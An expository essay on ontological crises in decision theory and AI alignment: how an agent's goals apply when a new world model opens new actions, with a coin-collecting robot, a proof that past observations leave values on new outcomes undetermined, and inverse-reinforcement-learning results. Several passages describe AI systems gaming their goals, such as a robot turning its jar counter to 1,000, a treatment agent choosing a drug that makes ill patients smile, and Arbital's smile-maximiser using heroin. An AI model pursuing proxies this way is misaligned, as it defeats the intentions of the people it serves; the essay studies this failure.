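# Preserving an agent's values when a new world model opens new actions

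## Agents, world models and goals

An agent that pursues a goal needs a model of the world, which it will sometimes replace with a better one. Its goal was defined in terms of the old model, so the goal may not apply to objects or actions that the old model left out. People face this problem when they give up a religious or scientific belief, and engineers would face it with any machine that learns more about the world than its designers knew. Work on the problem comes partly from decision theory, which studies how an agent's beliefs and values should cohere in its choices, and partly from research on artificial agents, where someone has to specify the goal.

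### Models and actions

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose between actions, an agent has to predict the results of each, and its world model is whatever it uses to do this. Machine-learning researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) applies it to any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, including systems that only watch a scene and predict how it will continue. For questions about goals, the relevant models also predict the results of the agent's own actions.

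A stricter definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by acting. An environment has a set of states, a set A of actions, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of that function whose error stays within some bound. For example, if a robot in a hall tries the left-hand door, its model might give a probability of 0.95 that it ends up in the kitchen and 0.05 that the door jams and it stays in the hall.

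Nobody needs to have built the model in as a separate part. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent which does well enough at a wide range of goals with several steps must already carry one, because an outside observer can recover the transition probabilities from its behaviour. Their algorithm sets the agent either-or goals, notes which alternative it goes for, and infers from many such choices which results the agent's behaviour treats as likelier. If the agent can handle sequences of up to n sub-goals, and δ is its worst rate of failure relative to the best possible agent, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

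√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a result happens half the time and the agent performs perfectly on sequences of up to 51 sub-goals, the error in the estimated probability is at most 0.1. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops both assumptions, but the estimate is worse when the agent randomises. So an agent can have a world model that it may later replace, even if its designers never gave it one.

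A model's ontology is the set of things, states and features it contains. This follows the computer science use of "ontology" for the way a particular system represents reality, as Pärnpuu (2016) explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, and this sense matters for goals, rather than the philosophical one, the study of what exists. The *Ontology* page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, who each group certain objects together as chairs. Their groups overlap almost entirely, so they can talk about chairs without trouble, though a tree stump might belong to only one of them. A single model can also work at several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, while knowing that the wings consist of atoms.

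Finally, *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) gives the agent a finite set of available actions and a model of what each one does. An affordance is an action that a world model represents as available. An agent's affordances can differ from the movements its body can make. For example, a robot's arm may have been strong enough all along to push open a panel in the wall, while its model didn't include the action "go through the door behind the panel" because it represented the panel as part of the wall.

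### Goals and where they apply

An outcome is a way things might turn out, in as much detail as matters to the agent. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An action can usually lead to more than one outcome, and so the agent weights the utility of each by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

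EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), summing over the outcomes o.

The orthodox rule for choosing between options is to prefer the one with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes this rule and its rivals.

In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes on philosophy, imagined a robot whose job is to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treats household objects as basic items that move according to roughly school-level physics, and it uses a crude psychology for the people and pets. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of coins it gets into a jar, and it has time to search one room. The living room has a 50 per cent chance of yielding six coins and otherwise yields none, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. The hall has a 90 per cent chance of yielding two coins and otherwise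 yields none, so its expected utility is 1.8. The robot searches the living room because its expected utility is higher.

If the robot's designers doubled every utility and added five, the robot would make the same choices, because utilities represent only how outcomes compare with one another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Bangkok's place on the scale depends on which gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam the traveller finds exactly as good as going to Bangkok for certain. A city the traveller has never thought about has no place on the scale until the traveller makes a new comparison, and the old comparisons don't determine the result.

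A utility function has a domain, the set of inputs for which it returns a value. The domain of the robot's function is descriptions of the house in terms of coins, rooms and a jar. In Wei Dai's story, a prankster "upgrades" the robot by replacing its model with one based on modern particle physics, and the robot crashes. The new model may well predict better, but it describes outcomes as arrangements of particles, for which the utility function has no value. In the formula above, the new model supplies every P(o | a), but u(o) is undefined for every outcome, so no action has an expected utility, including standing still. The coins are still under the sofa, but the new model describes them as some of the particles in the living room, and nothing in the robot's goal specifies which ones.

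This is an ontological crisis, because the agent's goal belongs to an old ontology and is not well defined in the new one. De Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named it. Other writers use the term more broadly. On LessWrong, it covers whatever an agent goes through when its model of reality changes, and the clear human example is a believer's loss of faith. Pärnpuu imagines a devout Christian who stops believing but still wants to help the poor, and who now justifies this by the common good instead of scripture. The Christian's problem is milder than the robot's, because poor people still exist in her new picture of the world and she only has to replace her reason for helping them. Wei Dai argued more broadly that people may face the robot's kind of problem too, since everyday values concern persons and pains, which are not among the basic ingredients of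 physics.

### Three ways a model can change

A new model may just predict the same things better. Suppose the robot learns that its owner now empties his pockets at the office, which lowers the chance of finding six coins in the living room from 50 to 20 per cent. The expected utility of searching there falls to 1.2, so the robot goes to the hall instead. Its behaviour has changed under the same utility function. Most learning is of this kind and poses no problem for goals.

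Or the new model may contain different things, as happened with the prankster's upgrade and with the move from atoms to subatomic particles in physics. Pärnpuu classes the physics example as a change of granularity, in which the same environment is described in finer detail. He distinguishes this from a change of context, in which the level of detail stays the same but the circumstances change what a category means. For example, pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and a grave insult in another. After a change of granularity, somebody has to work out which arrangements of the new things amount to the old ones. This can be easy or very hard, but they at least have an old thing to look for.

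The third possibility is that the new model contains different available actions, and this is where the problem of preserving values when new actions open up begins. In the wall panel example, the robot's model covers four rooms, and its outcomes are descriptions of those rooms and the jar. Then the owner loads a plan of the whole building, which shows the panel in the hall as an unlocked door to the neighbour's flat. The new model has the same kinds of thing as the old one, such as coins, rooms and doors. But the robot can now fetch coins from the neighbour's floor, and its utility function doesn't cover outcomes in which it does so.

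A natural repair is to extend the function. *Extension & Universality* (2015) describes the simplest case, in which the old ontology is part of the new one, as when a list of features (a, b, c) grows to (a, b, c, d, e). The extended function assigns values to the new items and keeps its old values on the old ones. For the robot, a coin from next door could count for 1, like any other coin, for 0, because the job was to collect the owner's change, or for −1, because taking it is theft. All three functions give the same value to every outcome inside the house. But if ten coins are certain to be on the neighbour's floor, the trip through the panel is worth 10, 0 or −10, depending on the function, and this determines whether the robot goes.

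These changes often happen together. Nuclear physics explained radioactive decay, replaced the indivisible atoms of chemistry with nuclei and electrons, and made it possible to split a nucleus deliberately. Distinguishing new actions from new objects is still useful, because an agent could translate every old object perfectly into its new ontology without knowing how to evaluate the new actions.

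An agent can change world models even if the old one has not failed. Its record contains only the results of actions it took. The robot had rolled past the panel a thousand times without pushing it, and both models predict what it saw, a painted panel that stayed shut. The two models give its whole history the same probability but differ about what would happen if it pushed the panel. The robot changes models because of the owner's plan. In other cases, the reason might be that the new model is simpler.

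Much larger differences can go unnoticed in the same way. LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes programmers who know only classical physics and patch its rules, however awkwardly, until they reproduce everything observed so far. The patched physics and the true physics then fit the same observations but have quite different ontologies. An agent's good track record is also weak reassurance about its model. The accuracy that Richens and colleagues guarantee for rare transitions is poor relative to the transitions' probability, so an agent can perform well while its model misses things that its actions seldom cause.

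The usual formal frameworks leave out new actions. Richens and colleagues fix the set of actions A in their theorem from the start, and de Blanc fixes the motor commands his agent can issue. Zhu also assumes a fixed set of actions, for simplicity, but notes that real agents differ in their actuators and tools, and suggests adding a variable for the kind of body the agent has. That variable would help an agent predict what a new tool does, but it would not give the agent a value for using the tool, because Zhu's framework takes the reward as a given function of state and action, and that function is undefined for actions outside the original set.

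Decision theory has the same gap. In Leonard Savage's version, an act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a stroll with two states (rain or no rain) and three outcomes (very comfortable, comfortable, or miserable and wet), which gives 3² = 9 possible acts, most of them only theoretical. If the walker realises that a fourth outcome is possible, such as a lift home from a stranger, there are 4² = 16. Each of the seven new acts includes the lift, and her preferences among the original nine give no information about how good it would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this sort of unawareness as a challenge to every existing theory of how one ought to choose.

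Suppose an agent adopts a new world model that agrees with the old one about everything the agent has seen, but also contains new actions with results that the agent's utility function never covered. How should the agent value those results, and is the maxim that "it all adds up to normality" enough to decide this?

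## What "it all adds up to normality" claims

The maxim comes from Greg Egan's 1992 science fiction novel *Quarantine*. The thought behind it appears in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Quarantine Quotes*, where the narrator mentions Rutherford's discovery that atoms are mostly empty space and asks, "did the ground become any less solid?"

The plot of the novel fits badly with the maxim. In *Quarantine*, many possible states of the world coexist until a person looks, and looking destroys all but one. The narrator, Nick, gets a brain modification that lets him postpone this, try thousands or millions of alternatives at once and keep one that succeeded. He could throw two dice and always get two sixes, which normally come up once in 36 throws. The discovery doesn't change anything people observed before it, but it lets them do things nobody could do before. It also gives them a reason to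 reconsider old actions, since an ordinary glance turns out to mean "slaughtering the people we might have been".

In *Quantum Mechanics and Quarantine* (2008), Egan wrote that he chose this premise for its "technological and existential ramifications" and never found it plausible. He added that Nick's feats would fail even if the premise were true. Every air molecule Nick disturbed would carry a trace of what he did, which would stop the alternatives from interfering with one another. A theorem from 1997 also rules out any general method for going straight to the one successful branch among many. So one has to work through a theory's physics to find out which new actions it allows. The maxim doesn't help, because the ground would be just as solid whether or not Nick's tricks worked.

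Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded LessWrong, adopted the phrase in his 2008 essay "Living in Many Worlds" and called it "Egan's law". He had been defending the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world. Some readers wondered whether fastening a seat belt in this branch made another self less likely to fasten one elsewhere. Yudkowsky answered that apples didn't stop falling when Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, and that many-worlds shouldn't change his readers' decisions either. He advised readers with a shaky grasp of many-worlds not to do anything strange because of it.

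Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions. He thought many-worlds made it more attractive to care about the average quality of life rather than the number of people, because plenty of people already exist in other branches. A commenter objected that the average over all branches is fixed, so nobody needs to worry about it. Yudkowsky replied that this violated Egan's law, since people ordinarily care about the future and try to steer it. But in the same discussion he said he had come to favour the average as a direct result of believing in a very large universe. He used the law to reject one change of values but accepted another with much the same origin, so he needed some further reason for treating them differently.

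### Four claims under one phrase

People use the phrase for at least four claims:

- A new theory must reproduce past observations.
- Ordinary true sentences, such as "the apple is green", stay true under the new theory.
- People should not change their conduct much when they adopt a new theory.
- Moral judgements should survive the change.

The claim about observations is hard to deny. If a theory implies that apples have been falling upwards, we can reject it without a new experiment. LessWrong defines adding up to normality as adding to our understanding "without changing what we already know to be true", which is a stronger claim because people think they know many things they have never observed.

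A philosophy student who posts as Esar tried to state the claim about ordinary sentences exactly, in a LessWrong post called *Adding up to normality*. Let n be everyday language and t the language of a theory. The theory adds up to normality if

for every sentence a in n, there is a sentence α in t such that a ↔ α.

If the apple is green, for example, physics must contain a sentence that is true in the same circumstances, perhaps about the wavelengths of light the apple reflects. Egan's law is then the claim that every true theory has this property. Esar could not find a good argument for it. Treating α as a translation of a doesn't provide one, because the sentence about wavelengths would then mean the same as "the apple is green" and couldn't explain it.

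The formula has another weakness for an agent with new actions. It covers every sentence of everyday language, but a theory that satisfies it can also contain any number of sentences with no everyday counterpart. For example, nuclear physics can preserve every truth about apples and add that a certain nucleus will split if a neutron hits it.

Several commenters told Esar that "normality" meant only the record of past observations. Esar answered that people have often observed a stick bend in a glass of water, although according to the correct theory it doesn't bend. The commenters replied that people had observed a bent image, which optics explains. One of them compared three theories: that there is no stick, only an illusion; that a straight stick looks bent because of optics; and that nobody ever saw anything bend. Only the third contradicts the observation, but the second is also better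 than the first because it predicts that the stick will look bent in water.

Esar pointed out that if normality contains only appearances, as this defence implies, then a theory in which nobody has free will can still add up to normality, so long as it explains why people seem to have it. But people had been citing Egan's law to show that many-worlds couldn't threaten free will or ethics. Esar's most persistent critic replied that the law still rules something out, just less than Esar wanted. That seems right, but the law rules out only theories that contradict the record, so it doesn't protect ethics.

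Rob Bensinger, another writer on LessWrong, drew a similar distinction in 2013 and offered the maxim "reality is weirdly normal". He held that a theory has to account for the world as people encounter it, but doesn't have to preserve their beliefs about it. A finished science will explain why people picture the world as they do, but it may also show that the picture is false. His examples of mistaking an expectation for data include the argument that time obviously flows, so physics will one day show that time is nothing like space, and the argument that an intelligence explosion sounds unusual, so it won't happen. Bensinger also warned that people can misdescribe their own experience, so even their reports of how things appear are open to correction.

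An agent's list of available actions is a belief in Bensinger's sense. The coin-collecting robot's belief that the hall had no other exit came from its old model rather than from observation, so the new model can contradict it.

### Keeping the plane steady

A second LessWrong post with the same title, *Adding Up To Normality* (2020) by orthonormal, defends the claim about conduct. It describes an airplane passenger at 35,000 feet who learns from a neighbour that the effect he thought kept planes in the air couldn't do so. The passenger has no reason to panic, because the plane has been flying all along and something must be keeping it up. Yet people do panic when the theory concerns their own lives. They conclude that morality is empty without their religion, or that their choices don't matter if many-worlds is true.

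After leaving a religion, the author feared becoming a nihilist and promised to change moral rules one at a time, each only after deciding on sober reflection that it was wrong. Over the next few months, the author dropped some obviously pointless rules. The author also noticed that this caution came from a wish to help people, which had survived the loss of faith. The author's general advice is to "keep steering the plane mostly as normal while you think about lift", with a warning not to change during such a crisis the rules you use to correct your other decisions.

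A commenter, Isnasene, replied that the advice depends on the plane's record. Someone flying the first plane who realises that they don't understand lift should land as soon as possible. Isnasene also argued that a new theory gives no reason to change an action only if the action depends on things people have already observed. For example, an activist might protect wildlife in the belief that wild animals live good lives, then hear that most of them live short and horrible ones. The forests look the same, but the activist had never observed how the animals' lives go, and the project depended on that. Isnasene wanted to replace the advice with a promise to make the best trade-off between risk and reward.

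Orthonormal answered that an ideal reasoner could safely do that, but that people in a crisis of faith tend to do rash things they would have reconsidered within a month. For most people, a way of life they have followed for years is reasonably safe. The two then largely agreed. Isnasene accepted that an activist shouldn't resign from a job that would be hard to get back, but thought a donor could stop giving at once, because it's easy to start again. Isnasene also suggested that the advice often works because a habit may serve purposes Y and Z as well as the purpose X that the person has in mind, so someone who drops it because of doubts about X loses Y and Z too. Orthonormal called this a good restatement of the main mechanism.

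The post appeared in March 2020, and another commenter, lincolnquirk, asked about the coronavirus, since anyone who had recited the maxim while reading the early news would have missed the chance to prepare. A third, khafra, proposed limiting the advice to situations where carrying on as normal is obviously not catastrophic. Orthonormal worried that panicking people would misjudge which situation they were in, and preferred to ask whether the outside world had changed massively at the same time as one's model. An edit to the post then made an exception for a plane that shows signs of dropping, and for someone who comes to believe that their next action could cause a major catastrophe. The advice in these cases is to try to land, meaning to get to a safer state where there is time to think.

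These amendments make the advice much better, but new actions are still a problem for it. When the robot's owner loaded the plan of the building, nothing changed in the outside world, since the panel had always been a door. The exception for catastrophes applies only if the robot can already tell which results would be catastrophic, and its utility function assigns no values to results in the neighbour's flat. So the robot would leave the door alone for now. This is reasonable caution and can be made more exact, but it doesn't settle how the robot should value the coins behind the door.

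Another commenter said the post conflated two arguments. The first is a claim from the philosophy of science that any theory worth considering must fit the observations to date. The second is a recommendation not to change one's behaviour much when adopting a new ontology. The commenter accepted both, but for separate reasons. They supported the recommendation because they thought the links between metaphysics and ethics were too complex and doubtful to guide daily life, and this argument does not depend on Egan's law.

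### Strange reasoning and familiar norms

LessWrong describes applying the maxim to ethics as a weaker extension of the principle. Its example is that a moral debate should generally end by explaining why people shouldn't eat babies. This is reasonable if people are more confident in that judgement than in any premise of an argument against it.

In 2023, Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, gave a less obvious example, which he called "acausal normalcy". A reader filed it under the Alignment Forum's *Adding Up to Normality* heading. It concerns acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate still cooperate because each can work out how the other reasons. In the usual story, humans simulate an alien civilisation that is simulating them. The humans then make some of the beautiful paperclips that the aliens value, and the aliens give some animals happy lives. Critch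 knew of people who had been badly distressed by such ideas, and he thought they had been dwelling on the worst possible trading partners.

He argued that nobody needs the nested simulations, because each side can write down a proof about the other. He relied on Payor's lemma, a result in logic. If □x means that x is provable, the lemma is that whenever one can prove

□(□x → x) → x,

one can prove x as well, in about six lines and without an infinite regress. With x as "both sides keep this norm", the condition is that they will keep it once they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. Critch also thought it inefficient to bargain with one civilisation at a time. It would be better to work out which norms nearly all of them could accept, and moral philosophers had very roughly been doing that for centuries. His main candidate was respect for boundaries, such as skin, fences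 and national borders, which people should cross only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

So some very odd premises lead to the familiar rule that one should ask before entering someone's home. This is only modest evidence that moral judgements survive a change of theory. Critch deferred the full argument about boundaries, and he stressed that people often break such norms and that AI systems wouldn't automatically follow them. A reader who had followed a related line of thought reached a much less familiar conclusion, that one's own values should guide one's actions only very slightly, because the best compromise depends on what everyone else in the universe values.

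Critch applied his norm to new actions when he wrote that aliens should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth, just as guests need consent to enter a house. The same norm would count against the robot's trip next door. But that conclusion rests on an argument about boundaries, and the fact that the robot's two models agree about every past observation doesn't strengthen it.

### From the same observations to the same conduct

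The step from "the new theory fits everything we have seen" to "we should go on as before" needs several premises. In the notation for expected utility, with A for the set of available actions, they are:

1. The old and new models give the same probability to everything the agent has observed.
2. They agree about the results of every old action: P_new(o | a) = P_old(o | a) for each outcome o and each a in A_old.
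3. The agent values those outcomes as it did before, so u(o) is unchanged.
4. **The set of available actions is unchanged: A_new = A_old.**
5. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

Premises 2 and 3 imply that every old action has the same expected utility as before. If the new world model adds no actions, the same action is still best, and the agent does what it would have done under the old model.

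Egan's law, read strictly, supplies only premise 1. Premise 2 can fail, as in the wildlife activist's case, where the new theory changes the results of protecting a forest without changing anything the activist has seen. Premise 3 can fail if, for example, a judge stops believing in free will. The judge may expect a prison sentence to have the same effects as before, but no longer see any value in giving people what they deserve.

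Premise 4 is easy to overlook because it seems to hold in Yudkowsky's own example, many-worlds. Nobody can reach the other branches, so believing in them doesn't add an action. One commenter on *Adding Up To Normality* stated this condition explicitly, saying that many-worlds need never affect anyone's morality unless someone finds a proven way to interact with their other selves. Another replied that Earth-centred and Sun-centred models predict the same positions for the stars in the sky, but that only the Sun-centred model made travel to the stars an option to consider. The first commenter called this an application, and added that anyone with a space programme and a theory of crystal spheres would want to explore the spheres without crashing into them. Both were describing actions that an agent considers only after adopting a particular model.

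A commenter elsewhere on LessWrong raised a sharper objection. Suppose a new physical theory fits every experiment so far but also implies that people can build a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute things no ordinary computer could, even with unlimited time and memory. People could then settle any conjecture that no whole number has a certain property, by using the machine to find out whether a search for a counterexample would ever stop. The commenter said such a world adds up "to extremes". Others replied that, as far as anyone knows, nobody can build such a machine, and one recalled the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's suggestion that if a theory allows one, that is evidence against the theory. This may be a good reason to doubt the new physics. But although apples would fall exactly as before, anyone who accepted the theory would have no reason to keep acting as if the machine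 were impossible.

New actions also make it unclear what "the same conduct" would be. The robot has always stayed inside the house, and it has always gone wherever it expected to find the most coins. Until its owner loaded the plan of the building, both habits led to the same actions. Now there are ten coins on the neighbour's floor, and the robot can keep only one habit.

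## Why matching old observations does not settle new actions

The coins next door are a hard case, but many new actions are easier. If the building plan had shown only a second door from the hall to the living room, the robot could have used it without any doubt about what the coins in the living room were worth. An exact definition of a new affordance helps separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

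For each action a, let R(a) be the set of outcomes that a model allows as results of a, meaning those for which P(o | a) > 0. A model contains a new affordance if either of these holds:

- It includes an action that the old model lacked.
- It includes an old action a, but R_new(a) contains an outcome that R_old(a) did not.

The second condition matters because an agent can gain new options even if it can't make any new movements. The robot could always push against the wall panel, but in the old model this left it in the hall, while in the new one it ends up in the neighbour's flat.

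### Four kinds of new affordance

Some new actions lead only to familiar outcomes. Suppose the second door saves the robot enough time to search both the living room and the hall. The expected number of coins rises from 3 to 3 + 1.8 = 4.8. The robot should use the door, because its existing utility function already covers every possible result (none, two, six or eight coins).

However, an outcome is familiar only in the details that the old model represents. If the short cut crosses a freshly varnished floor, the function still returns 4.8 because varnish was never one of its inputs, so the robot would drive over the varnish without any sign of trouble. The robot in Wei Dai's story crashed when its function had no value to return, which made the failure visible.

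Other new affordances lead to a new kind of outcome that the old function doesn't cover, like the trip to the neighbour's flat.

An old action can also turn out to have consequences the agent hadn't recognised. Suppose the plan shows that the neighbour's bedroom is directly under the living room, so the robot's night-time searches have probably been waking the neighbour all along. The robot can't avoid the problem by sticking to its old actions, because searching at night is one of them and its function doesn't cover waking the neighbour. The wildlife activist was in the same position after hearing how short most wild animals' lives are.

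Finally, an action may change the agent's own sensors or values. Say a counter on the jar's lid shows the robot how many coins are inside, and the new model shows that the robot could turn the counter to 1,000 by hand. The reading and the number of coins have always matched, so nothing in the robot's history shows which of them it was supposed to increase. If the robot can rewrite its utility function, it also matters which function evaluates the change. A robot that assigns every outcome a utility of a million and stops collecting coins does very well by the new function but badly by the old one. The expected utility formula uses the function the agent has when it chooses, so the change would score badly, but only if that function covers outcomes in which the agent has different goals.

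### A proof of the gap

Let O be the set of outcomes that the old utility function u covers. Suppose the new model agrees with the old one about the results of every old action, and therefore about everything the agent has observed by taking them. It adds one action, b, which is certain to lead to an outcome o* outside O. For any number k, define a function u_k by

u_k(o) = u(o) for every o in O, and u_k(o*) = k.

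Every u_k is an extension of u, since it agrees with u wherever u has a value. Let M be the highest expected utility of any old action. No old action leads to o*, so M does not depend on k, while the expected utility of b is k. If k is greater than M, the agent should take b, and if k is less than M, it should take its best old action. So b is the best choice under infinitely many extensions of u, and an old action is best under infinitely many others.

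No record of old actions can be evidence for one value of k over another, because the functions differ only on an outcome that has never occurred. The functions also preserve every comparison between old options, so requiring the agent to keep its old preferences as its awareness grows doesn't determine k either.

The argument also works if the new action is a gamble. Suppose b leads to o* with probability p and otherwise to familiar outcomes with an average utility of m. Then b is best when

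k > (M − (1 − p)m) / p.

If the panel is unlocked half the time, and the robot otherwise turns back and finds one coin in the hall, the threshold is (3 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 5. The trip is worthwhile if the neighbour's coins are worth more than five of the owner's.

The old outcomes keep their utilities whatever k is, so choosing k is not just rescaling the utility function. The proof does not settle whether anything besides the old function and the record could determine k.

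### Smiles and health

The same problem can arise when a goal has two descriptions that have always applied together. Suppose an agent chooses treatments for patients with a certain illness. In its old model, patients smile if they recover and don't smile otherwise. They recover with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.2 if not. The agent assigns a value of 10 to a patient recovering and smiling, and 0 to a patient doing neither. Then a new drug appears. Patients who take it smile with probability 0.95 but recover with probability only 0.2.

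| Action | Chance of health | Chance of a smile | Expected utility if health counts | Expected utility if smiles count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |
| New drug | 0.2 | 0.95 | 2 | 9.5 |

An agent that values smiles will switch to the drug, and one that values health will continue the treatment. Before the drug existed, both agents would have made the same choice for every patient.

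The new outcome here is a patient who smiles but is still ill. Let k be its utility. If every healthy patient smiles, the drug produces this outcome with probability 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, and the drug's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.75k = 2 + 0.75k. This is higher than 7 if k is above about 6.7. If the agent counts smiles, k is 10, and if it counts health, k is 0. The agent could also think a smile that hides an illness is worse than a frown that doesn't, which would make k negative and the drug worse than doing nothing. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this sort of breakdown model splintering.

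Arbital's *Context disaster*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives an earlier example in which programmers train a machine to make people smile. While the machine is weak, it can do this only by performing its tasks well. Later it discovers tickling, then heroin, and eventually it fills the galaxies with molecular smiley faces. The article also gives the general pattern, where U is the machine's utility function and V is its programmers' values, with V = 0 if they never run the machine. Maximising U over a narrow set of options gives an expected V above 0, but maximising it over a wider set gives an expected V below 0.

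In Arbital's example, the machine's utility function already covers molecular smiley faces, because it counts them as smiles. But the programmers can't tell from the machine's early behaviour how it will use options it doesn't yet have.

### What an observer can infer

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour. The goal is a reward function, which gives a number to each step from a state s, by an action a, to a state s′. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even if the data are unlimited. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what happens when someone infers a reward function in one environment and uses it in another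 where actions have different results.

An agent on a slippery grid illustrates the problem. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. Suppose there are two possible reward functions. The first gives 3 for a step straight right, −3 for a step straight left and 0 for everything else. The second gives −3 for straight right, 3 for straight left, 3 for either diagonal to the right and −3 for either diagonal to the left. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both functions, since (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = (−3 + 3 + 3)/3. Trying to go left earns an average of −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns an average of 0. But if the grid stops being slippery, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

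Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen after any change in the results of actions, even a small one in a single state. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a larger distance means that an agent could do worse by following the wrong one. Under all three standard models of how behaviour depends on reward, two functions that fit the old behaviour can be at distance 1 in the new environment. The theorem also applies to the wall panel if we count the neighbour's flat as a state that the old model treated as unreachable.

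The robot knows its own values for familiar outcomes, so a change in their probabilities alone isn't a problem for it. The observer in this theorem is worse off because it has to infer those values from the robot's behaviour.

### Simplicity, rarity and definite values

Requiring an agent to choose the simplest extension only partly answers the proof. This rule excludes many strange extensions, such as valuing health until 2030 and smiles afterwards, but "count the healthy patients" and "count the smiling patients" are about equally simple. Which extension is simplest can also depend on the new model's vocabulary. "The owner's coins" is a short description if the model has a basic term for ownership, but "coins in these four rooms" is shorter if it has only terms for locations.

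Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a related result about people who don't always act rationally. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, well or badly. The behaviour is p(R). Now define an opposite planner −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

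(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Someone who pursues health fairly competently behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and gets almost everything wrong. The two descriptions are about equally complex, because a very short instruction can reverse both the goal and the planning. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language can give any chosen description the shortest program. They concluded that an observer needs some assumptions about what people value or how they plan, and can't get these assumptions from observation alone.

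This is only an analogy for the robot, which knows its old utility function and has no reason to consider its negative. But preferring the simplest extension also requires an assumption about values. According to Skalse and Abate, choosing a simple reward function will probably give a good result if the true one is probably simple and the simple functions that fit the data are all close to one another. The patient example fails the second condition, because two simple functions fit the data but are far apart.

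*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more dismissive, calling simplicity vague and its relevance to decision making obscure. It quotes a recent defence by Sterkenburg, who justifies the preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple. His defence comes from statistical learning theory, whose usual guarantees cover new cases from the same source as the data. Arbital compares this to drawing from a barrel, where the guarantees cover later draws from that barrel but not from a different one. The new drug is like a different barrel, so the guarantees do not cover it. Later data can correct a scientist who chose too simple a theory, but an agent that gives the drug because it values smiles will see 95 per cent of its patients smile, as it predicted, and so that result will not correct it.

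An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action with the highest score, so one unusual option can matter more than a thousand ordinary ones. A second reply, that new options are rare and mostly new routes to familiar outcomes, is probably true of everyday life but does not remove this problem. Suppose each new treatment has a 1 per cent chance of producing smiles so easily that it outscores every real cure. Among 100 independent new treatments, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

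New options are also more common for an agent whose job is to discover things. In *The Voyage of Novelty*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen observes that people want advanced AI to help them understand what they don't yet understand. New understanding tends to have uses nobody was looking for. For example, the scientists who first studied nuclear radiation were curious about the world and hoped for abundant energy, but their work made nuclear weapons possible (Benson-Tilsen, *Does Novel Understanding Imply Novel Agency / Values?*, 2022).

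A third reply is that the agent always valued something definite. Perhaps it cared about health, and smiles were only a sign of health. Then k is 0, and the drug is no better than doing nothing. This may well be right for a human doctor, who can think about why smiles seemed good in the first place. But the agent still has to find out which thing it valued, and it can't do that from its record of treated and untreated patients.

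Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result by Amin and Singh that an observer can resolve the ambiguity old observations leave about an agent's values by watching a perfectly rational agent in environments that cover every possible way actions could work. For example, the observer could offer the agent a pill that makes patients smile without curing them. But the agent can make that choice only if it already has a value for smiling patients who are ill. If its utility function is just a list of numbers for old outcomes, there may be no further fact about what it valued.

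### Does new understanding bring new values?

In a 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen asks whether a mind that comes to understand something new must also change its values. One argument that it must change them is similar to the proof above. A mind uses its own language to describe the possible worlds it values. New understanding changes that language, and translating the old values into the new language may involve "free choices". The number k is one such choice.

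Benson-Tilsen also argues that the parts of a mind that rely on an idea without understanding it can't fully check whether the idea's recommendations are neutral. An idea needs a mind to apply it. A computer simulation of a coffee cup doesn't by itself help anyone pick up the cup or talk about it. If new ideas arrive faster than a mind can absorb them, something else has to apply them, and it may have aims of its own. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is a particular risk when people use a program to search for solutions they don't understand, because a program that keeps finding new understanding is likely to be an agent.

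These arguments lead to a dilemma: an agent's values shift if it fully absorbs the new understanding, but if it keeps the understanding separate, it has to coexist with a second agent whose aims may conflict with its own. Benson-Tilsen suspects that absorbing the understanding is better, and that values must somehow be compatible with doing so.

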